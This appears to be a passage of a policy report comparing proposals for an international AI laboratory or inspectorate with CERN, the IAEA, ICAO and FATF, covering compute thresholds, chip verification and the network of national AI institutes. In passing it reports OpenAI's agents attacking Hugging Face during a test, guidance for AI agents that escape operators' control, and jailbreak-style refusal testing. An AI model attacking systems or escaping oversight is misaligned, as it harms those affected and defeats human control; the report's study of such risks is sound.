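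*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Member states would jointly support a highly secure laboratory and share the benefits of its work. They would also enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else, though companies could still make narrower systems. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether states would agree to this and which laws they would need.

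European politicians have also used the name "CERN for AI" for a different kind of project. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models, and compared the partnership with companies to a CERN for AI. In November 2025 it launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a scheme that pools computing power, data and researchers for the use of AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a fuller blueprint in 2025 for a European laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost tens of billions of euros over its first few years. All three are meant at least partly to help Europe catch up.

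| Proposal | Members | Would it train frontier models? | What would private developers do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Britain, then any country that joins | Not its purpose | Open their models to inspection |
| Jones's safety laboratory | Many states, by agreement | Probably not | Provide access and information |
| MAGIC | States that sign the moratorium | Yes, and nobody else could | Stop developing advanced AI |
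| European gigafactories | The EU, its states and companies | Yes, by supplying the computers | Train their own models there |

People who want to slow AI down and people who want Europe to build it faster could both support a CERN for AI.

### What would it cost?

CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is roughly $2 billion a day, so they spend about as much in a day as CERN does in a year. The €20 billion for gigafactories would cover less than two weeks of the four companies' spending.

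The comparison is partly unfair, because much of this money goes on data centres that serve customers, and a research laboratory would have few. The laboratory's costs would depend largely on whether it trained its own models. With $1.6 billion a year, it could train about three at $500 million each, with little left for salaries. If a thorough set of tests cost $10 million (an invented figure), the same money would pay for 160 of them. A group of mid-sized states could therefore easily afford a shared testing laboratory, but probably not a shared competitor to OpenAI. The UN panel estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else.

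An AI laboratory could start work sooner than CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent over a decade designing and building. The laboratory could begin with a few thousand chips and add more as money arrived, though Krasodomski and colleagues noted that the chips were in short supply.

Under MAGIC, private companies would have to stop training advanced models, so the laboratory would no longer have to outspend them and could in principle take over some of their computers. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against a public laboratory that competes with companies than against one that replaces them. But replacing them would require the United States and China to agree, and to have some way of knowing that nobody is training such a model in secret.

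### Could it be as open as CERN?

An AI laboratory could not publish as freely as CERN, which can release almost everything because a paper on the Higgs boson does not help anyone build a bomb. A paper on how to get nerve-agent instructions out of a chatbot might well help someone make a nerve agent. The laboratory could publish its general methods and its research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), but it would have to restrict some results to governments and the developer concerned. It would also have to keep some test questions secret, as Sentinel's designers recognised, because a company might train its next model on published questions and make the test worthless.

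A laboratory with many member states would find it hard to keep secrets. Every member would want its scientists in the building, and a company would worry about who could copy its model. A stolen copy would be worth far more to a rival developer or a hostile government than anything at CERN. The laboratory could admit only allies, but then it would lose much of its advantage over a national institute, because China would have no more reason to trust it than to trust AISI.

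Some work avoids this problem. Jones suggested that interpretability research may not need the latest models, and anyone can download an open model. A laboratory with Chinese and American staff could study open models without asking either country's companies for secrets. It could also develop methods for each country's institute to apply to that country's closed models. Such a laboratory would be useful, though more modest than most of the proposals.

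### Who would work there?

Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a European version, told a German magazine that such a laboratory would be a "beacon" for talent from around the world. Particle physicists go to CERN because it has a machine that no university can afford. In AI, though, companies have the best machines and also pay more. Jones worried that a public laboratory without the newest models would be less attractive to researchers, and that safety staff who moved there would be further from the systems they wanted to watch.

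There is some evidence that an international laboratory could recruit good researchers. AISI had hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months of opening, although it could not match those companies' computing power. It could offer them the chance to advise a government and examine several companies' models. An international laboratory could also copy CERN's use of visitors, letting researchers come for a year while keeping their university jobs. AISI's closeness to ministers would be harder to copy, because no single government would be the laboratory's main customer.

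Even a council like CERN's, on which many states have votes, could not stop a company from withdrawing access after an unwelcome result. Jones said that AI companies, unlike aerospace firms, were not required by law to share safety information.

### Would a safety laboratory speed up AI?

Safety research can make AI more capable or more profitable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about safety, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. The method made chatbots safer in some ways, but it also helped start the commercial race that worries safety researchers.

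The danger is greatest if the laboratory trains frontier models itself. It would have to either publish its advances, which would help every other developer, or keep them secret, which would make it look like another competitor. Governments that spent billions of euros on it would probably also expect some economic return. The gigafactories are openly intended to produce one, so it would be a mistake to count them as safety spending, even if some models trained in them turn out to be unusually trustworthy.

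Blair and Hague proposed that Sentinel should seek to understand frontier AI, but advance it only if safety improved too. This rule is reasonable but can be hard to apply. A method for finding faults in a model's reasoning could be used to correct dangerous behaviour or to build a better product, and the laboratory would not always know which use would matter more. When in doubt, it could delay publication and show the work to other institutes first. A laboratory that only tests models is less likely to advance their capabilities, though a developer can still use a good test as a target for its next model.

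MAGIC addresses the race directly, because no other developer could use what the laboratory learned. But a single laboratory would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled it would control the most powerful technology in the world. Giving member states equal votes would help, though it would not protect countries outside the consortium. A large state that secretly continued its own development could also gain a lead while everyone else had stopped.

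For these reasons, the case for an international laboratory is strongest if it tests models and develops methods, and weakest if it competes to build more advanced models. A panel to assess the evidence should come first, partly because two already exist and partly because the gaps they list would show what the laboratory should work on.

### What became of Sentinel

Blair and Hague published their plan on 13 June 2023. They also recommended that the Foundation Model Taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and five days later the government announced that the taskforce's new chair, Hogarth, would do so. In an essay that April, Hogarth had already called for an international research institution where scientists could work on AI safely and without a profit motive.

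Britain did build a public laboratory that researches and tests frontier AI, as the plan proposed, but AISI differs from Sentinel in most other ways. Sentinel was meant to have the freedoms of ARIA, a research funding agency that Parliament exempted from some of the usual rules, whereas AISI is part of a government department. Blair and Hague compared Sentinel's needs with the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind used to spend, and advised the government not to fund the laboratory if it could not afford one that mattered globally. They thought the taskforce's £100 million was a step in the right direction but too small. AISI became useful with much less than DeepMind's budget, which suggests that they set the minimum too high for a body that tests models without training them.

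The plan was less successful internationally. It gave Sentinel five years, until the middle of 2028, to become the core of an international regulator broadly comparable to the IAEA. By December 2026, AISI had no regulatory powers even in Britain, and no other country had joined as a voting member. The plan was based partly on the expectation that the American government would hesitate to do such research in public laboratories. But the American government announced its own institute less than five months later, and other governments followed. They then had less reason to join an institute whose rules and staff Britain had already chosen. CERN's founders had avoided this problem by agreeing on votes and costs before they built anything.

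AISI's most international product is the International AI Safety Report. Through the report's secretariat, Britain has helped experts from many countries agree on a description of the evidence, which is closer to the IPCC's work than to CERN's or the IAEA's. That gives Britain some influence over what governments read, but the UN panel now does similar work for all 193 member states. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to Mila (2026), the Quebec research institute Bengio founded.

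## Could an international institute set rules and inspect compliance?

An international inspectorate would need rules clear enough that others can tell when a state has broken them, and other states willing to punish it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named three bodies as precedents: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The IAEA is the best known of the three and may be the hardest to copy.

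### Nuclear inspectors

IAEA inspectors spend much of their time checking countries' accounts of their nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Every other member must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's records, measure samples, and install seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They want to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

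This system failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The agency learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, under which governments declare more of their nuclear industry and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, but signing is optional. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed a deal that would let the Saudis enrich uranium without signing the protocol, as Murphy reported in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that an arrangement close to the protocol on some points was being prepared.

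If inspectors find a serious breach, Grossi reports it to the agency's board of 35 states. The board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five recognised nuclear powers, can veto them. The process can also be slow. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council first imposed sanctions 15 months later. If AI progresses at the pace the UN's scientific panel cites, AI systems would be able to complete software tasks roughly 4 to 13 times as long after such a delay.

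Iran also shows that inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when a state keeps them out. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency calculated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Nobody outside Iran has since been able to confirm where it is, according to Arab News' *IAEA head urges Iran to reengage as western powers seek UN referral*. Iran calls routine inspections "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by its state broadcaster, Press TV. In September 2026 Grossi said that his inspectors had made only one visit in more than six months, to the Bushehr power station (*AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026)). That month the United States,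 Britain, France and Germany drafted a resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council. In November the agency was still asking Iran to let its inspectors back into the main sites, according to Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*.

States can stay out or leave. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a member may withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy worried in 1963 might have them by 1975. Inspections are only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded several allies to go without them. But a country that wants to reassure its neighbours can invite in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and without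 the agency it would have no good way to reassure them.

### Aviation auditors

ICAO audits governments and leaves them to oversee the airlines. Its 193 member states elect a council of 36, which sets minimum standards for things like pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. A government that cannot or will not meet a standard may "file a difference", which means telling ICAO how its own rules differ from the standard. Since 1999 ICAO's auditors have visited governments to check whether they have an aviation law and enough qualified inspectors, and whether they make airlines fix the problems the inspectors find. ICAO publishes the results and labels the most serious failures "significant safety concerns".

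The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft, but its members can keep one another's airlines out. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state may refuse another's certificates if the rules behind them fall short of ICAO's minimum standards. When ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The United States carried out its own review and barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

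A government can refuse an audit, but other countries would probably then restrict its airlines' flights. This penalty doesn't require a Security Council vote, and Japan could impose it alone. It works because landing in Japan mattered more to Thai airlines than it did to Japan.

### Listing by peers

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It is not based on a treaty, and its secretariat in Paris is small. It publishes 40 recommendations, one of which is that banks should know who their customers are. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, either as members or through regional partner bodies.

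Officials from other countries carry out FATF's reviews. They read a country's laws, then visit for about two weeks to question police, regulators and banks. They judge separately whether the right laws exist and whether those laws work, because a government can pass a law and never enforce it. FATF's members then debate the report. A country with serious gaps gets a plan of action and a place on what is commonly called the grey list. The worst cases go on a black list, and FATF asks its members to take measures against them.

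Banks do much of the punishing by checking payments to a listed country more closely or by no longer doing business there. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The true effect may be smaller, since a country with weak laws could also lose investors for other reasons, but finance ministers want to avoid the list.

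FATF has a fairness problem. Most of the countries it can list have no vote of their own. For years the United States had serious gaps in its rules on disclosing who owns companies, yet FATF never put it on the grey list.

| Body | What it inspects | Who can refuse | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and sites | States outside the treaty, and in practice any state that shuts its sites | Referral to the Security Council, perhaps sanctions |
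| ICAO | A government's supervision of aviation | A government can file a difference or turn auditors away | Other countries may keep out its airlines |
| FATF | Laws against money laundering, and their results | Any government, since no treaty binds it | Listing, slower payments and lost investment |

### Certifying countries

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They expected it to be hard to keep the standards up to date with the technology. They also thought adequate monitoring of AI across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but were more hopeful about agreements between smaller rivals.

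In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the first paper, proposed an International AI Organization modelled on arrangements in aviation and finance. It would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or individual models. If Brazil joined and passed a law requiring AI developers to hold a licence, the organisation would check that the Brazilian regulator enforced the law before certifying Brazil. If the regulator later stopped enforcing it, Brazil would lose its certificate. Other members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include Brazilian AI, and could also refuse to sell Brazil specialised chips. The organisation could make imposing both bans a condition of certification, so each new member would make it more expensive for non-members to stay out.

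Governments should find this scheme easier to accept because foreign inspectors would not need to examine the inside of a company's model. Ministers already let ICAO judge their aviation regulators. But the organisation assessing AI regulators would have to tell a working regulator from one that exists only on paper, and few people anywhere can judge a frontier safety test.

The penalty may also be weaker than in aviation. Most of the companies that build frontier models are American, and a country that banned every product made with American AI would hurt itself badly. It would also struggle to identify those products, now that companies use AI to write software and answer customers. A large group of importers that included the European Union might manage a narrower ban, such as one on buying AI services directly from uncertified countries. The chip ban depends on the few countries that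 make advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. Jurisdictional certification could therefore put real pressure on a mid-sized country with a careless regulator, but much less on the United States. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

### Draft treaties

Other authors start from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) gave much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods.

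The draft agreement limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). A developer could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without approval. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be prohibited. By the estimates it cites, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, so the agreement would prohibit another training run on that scale. People could continue to use existing models.

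The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low so that a permitted group of chips would take a long time to reach the prohibited amount of computation. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for prohibition. Somebody could connect many such groups, but they would have to buy a lot of chips without attracting attention.

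The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and would add others as necessary, so Britain would have no seat at first. Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the two countries host most frontier development. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months if America paused alone, and that someone else would catch up after perhaps a couple of years if only the two countries paused. Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to take part, and would "disrupt" dangerous projects if nothing else worked. A talk on the same research, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, lists destroying infrastructure as a possible measure.

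Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it is worth these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% could still reasonably want inspections, but would probably not accept all the drawbacks. As Iran illustrates, the threat of force also gives governments a reason to hide what inspectors are looking for. An accurate declaration of a country's data centres would reveal their locations to an attacker.

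### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

Hindustan Times noted that the 22 leaders who called for an international institution in September 2026 left its technical thresholds to later negotiations. Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched the call with Norway's prime minister. According to Enikos' *AI*, he said he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved.

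He had Donald Trump in mind. Trump told the General Assembly that America "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Earlier that month every G20 country had endorsed his government's Carolina Principles, which are not binding and urge countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). The leaders of three G20 members, Australia, Canada and Germany, still signed the call for an international institution. The two positions may be compatible, because a body that verifies an agreement need not regulate companies itself. The British government has asked for less than the 22 leaders did. The four guardrails that Andy Burnham set out in November include having independent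 experts assess how well companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but he did not propose an international inspectorate.

The heads of the leading laboratories went further than many politicians. OpenAI wrote in June that an international organisation should enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary. A week earlier Anthropic had said that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum to set standards, analyse risks and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation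 Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. The forum would also bring OpenAI customers. A country that lost access for breaking the rules might turn to a Chinese supplier.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He did not want a halt. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explained that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown would not let it overtake America. A Toda Peace Institute critique of his coalition of democracies objected that a biological weapon or a failure of control would affect members and outsiders alike.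 That is true, but a small group can still be a good place to start. Seven rich countries founded FATF, and its rules now reach almost every country. However, those rules could spread because outsiders needed the founders' banks, whereas China has its own AI companies.

### What could inspectors check?

Computer chips are the easiest part of AI to count. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, few companies can make them, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and tracking new ones from the factory.

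Inspectors could visit a data centre and count its chips today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established. It also describes a newer method that requires no visit, in which a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A few such computers in different cities could therefore show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai, but they could not show what the chip is doing.

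*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says governments could carry out physical inspections now, but warns that visits are labour-intensive and do not allow continuous monitoring. To detect deliberate deception, inspectors would also want to arrive at short notice, take some chips apart and run monitors designed to catch cheating. The paper cites other researchers who judge that this level of assurance is not yet feasible.

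Working out what the chips are doing is harder. The same chip can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the two jobs can look much alike from outside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors evidence of what the whole cluster did without requiring both sides to trust the same chip. The method is still at the research stage, and someone else would need to check the raw recordings against the owner's account.

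*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with a serious effort, could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. They would need to design special monitoring equipment and install it in the data centres. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which makes its conclusion more credible. Still, nobody has tried such a system between two hostile states, and AI could change a lot in the few years it would take to develop one.

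People can check things that equipment cannot. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would see how a company trains its models as well as what it releases. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and proposes that the law should require them. These evaluators might satisfy the American public without satisfying the Chinese government, which would want a say in choosing them. Nuclear inspection has the same difficulty, since a state may reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

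### One training run, from declaration to sanction

A hypothetical country, Arcadia, has signed an agreement that uses the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft. An Arcadian company wants to train a model using 5 × 10²³ operations, half the prohibited amount. It tells its government that it will use 1,000 chips for 15 days, and the government passes the declaration to the international agency.

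Before the training run, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They also check the equipment that records electricity use and network traffic. The agency then approves the run and the inspectors leave.

At their next visit, the inspectors see from the electricity records that all 1,000 chips ran at full power for 45 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips could have done about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the limit. The company says it finished training on day 15 and then used the chips to serve customers, which the agreement allows. The electricity records alone therefore don't prove that the company broke the limit.

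If the company is telling the truth, customers' questions must have entered the building and answers must have left it. The inspectors find very little of either in the traffic records. They ask to watch the company repeat a small part of the work on the same data, to see whether the results match its original records. The company refuses because its training methods are trade secrets.

Arcadia's government must now either order the company to cooperate or support the company. Cooperation might mean letting inspectors check the results in a sealed room but take nothing away. If the government orders cooperation and the company turns out to have broken the rules without the government's knowledge, it might fine the company and stay in good standing. If the government supports the company, the agency reports to the council that it cannot verify Arcadia's declaration. The agency doesn't accuse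 Arcadia of cheating, because the evidence doesn't prove that, and Arcadia's allies emphasize that it has not been found to have cheated.

The United States and China have to agree on a response. If Arcadia is a close partner of either, they may do nothing. If it isn't, members stop selling it chips, and perhaps AI services too. Arcadia's existing chips will keep working for several years, so the embargo will have little effect at first. Arcadia can end the embargo by admitting the inspectors and destroying the model, but the inspectors will have no reliable way to confirm that it hasn't kept a copy.

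The agency would need continuous monitoring, even though occasional visits are easier to arrange. The 1,000 chips would have crossed the limit around day 29, two weeks after the declared end of the run. Inspectors who read the records every week could have asked questions before the model existed, while visits every three months would almost certainly have come too late.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

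McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, noted that some researchers find nuclear arms control a useful guide to AI, while others think the comparison distracts from what is new about AI. McNamara also noted that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years.

In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Tim Fist said that seismic monitoring made it possible to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, because distant instruments can detect an underground explosion. Equipment that records what data centres do might play the same role for AI. Good instruments are not enough on their own, though. States adopted the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

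The most obvious difference between AI models and nuclear material is that a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stealing 25 kilograms of enriched uranium leaves a shortfall that an inspector can measure. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can therefore help prevent a dangerous model from being built, but they can't do much to recover one that has leaked. Running a leaked model for many customers still takes a lot of chips, which gives the authorities some chance of noticing, but a small group with a single harmful purpose would need far fewer.

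Better algorithms undermine fixed limits on computation. The amount of fissile material a bomb needs changes slowly, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, though some of that may come from cheaper chips. If better methods alone halved the computation required each year, then within seven years a run too small to need monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft could produce a model as capable as one trained today at the prohibited threshold. The agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and so inspect more and more people.

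Scher and colleagues propose to slow this down by restricting research as well as training, and to find violations through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checking the runs on monitored chips for suspicious new methods. That could expose someone who developed a method in secret and then needed a large, declared data centre to use it, but not someone who did both in secret data centres. A new algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics, so a government that seriously tried to stop such research would have to monitor what scientists write and say to each other. An authoritarian government could easily abuse that power. Limits on large training runs are much easier to defend, even though they would have to become tighter over time.

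A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a product would have come too late. If developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, some of the most dangerous systems may never go on sale. Certification enforced by import bans would do little to control those systems, because no product would cross a border. Inspectors could count a developer's chips from outside, but to learn what its models were doing they would need to be in the building, and the developer's own government would have to let them in.

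## Do the national institutes already form an international one?

Ten governments belong to the International Network, which is so far much looser than an inspectorate. Its members compare methods and sometimes test the same model together, but each still hires its own staff, funds its own work and negotiates its own access to companies' models.

### Who belongs

The Network grew out of a statement that governments released at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and they met in San Francisco that November. The United States was the first chair. The European Union takes part through its AI Office, which enforces EU law on general-purpose AI, and France also has its own seat. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024)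 describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) listed three subjects for them to work on: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems.

Donald Trump won the American election two weeks before the launch, and the Network soon lost direction. It had no settled chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July, according to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute. Members also disagreed about the Network's name. The Americans wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards" and the British wanted "Security", to match their own institutes' new names, while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "Safety", according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

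In December 2025 the members settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which avoids all three words. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain had become Network Coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the members met in Seoul in July 2026, lists the same ten members.

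China and India are not members of the Network. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025, and the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. In February 2025 Chinese universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a loose counterpart to the national institutes. China's absence matters more for testing, because Chinese companies build more leading models than companies from any other country except the United States. Members can download and test China's open models without permission, but they can't see its unreleased ones or compare methods with the people who test them.

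### What the members can do

The institutes differ so much that their budgets are hard to compare. The table's figures come from different years, and some are spending plans that governments announced.

| Body | Money and staff | Power over developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None | Tests of frontier models, safety research |
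| US centre | $10 million a year | None | Tests for national security risks, voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its duties | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine companies | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose AI |
| Japan | Part of a government IT agency; no comparable figure | None | Guidance and test methods |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its parent research centre, announced in 2022 | None | Testing across languages, tests of AI agents |
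| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | None | Safety research, evaluation methods |
| South Korea | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | None of its own | Evaluation and policy research |
| France | Draws on staff of existing public bodies | None of its own | Evaluation and security research |
| India (not a member) | A hub that works through universities; no comparable figure | None | Research projects and tools |

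Only the AI Office can punish developers. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also has to write guidance, help companies comply and promote European AI, so only some of its staff test models. The other institutes rely on companies' cooperation or test models that anyone can use.

The United States has most of the leading developers, but its institute's budget is only slightly larger than Canada's, which works out at roughly US$7 million a year.

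### What happened to the US centre

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told its staff to test for risks to national security, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. He also asked them to assess rival countries' AI and to resist what he considered needless foreign regulation of American technology. The centre therefore kept its testing work but also became an advocate for American industry. The institute's advisory consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the consortium's six working groups still covers chemical and biological security.

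By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The institute's funding hardly changed after 2024, when Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, but its leadership changed a great deal. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had started asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said anonymously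 that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that access to the president could bring the centre more money.

The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it released ten voluntary practices, written with two American security agencies, for companies whose AI agents escape their operators' control during training or testing. But it has stopped publishing its test results, which foreign institutes need if they are to rely on American testing.

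### Testing together

The Network's joint tests are the best evidence of how far its members can rely on one another. Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the first in October and November 2024, on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They gave it school mathematics problems and questions about short texts, including some questions that the texts did not answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that these tests were probably too easy for the model, but the members wanted to find out whether three laboratories would get the same result.

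The three institutes' results differed at first. On the mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final number. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

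The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American institute recorded a score of 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3, mainly because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. An institute should do that work if it wants to know what a model can do at its best, but perhaps not if it wants to know how ordinary users will fare. Two institutes can therefore publish scores nine points apart without either making a mistake, unless they agree beforehand what they are measuring.

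Singapore led the second exercise with Japan and Britain, and published first results in February 2025. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. They tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). People who knew each language then marked the answers, as did a third AI model.

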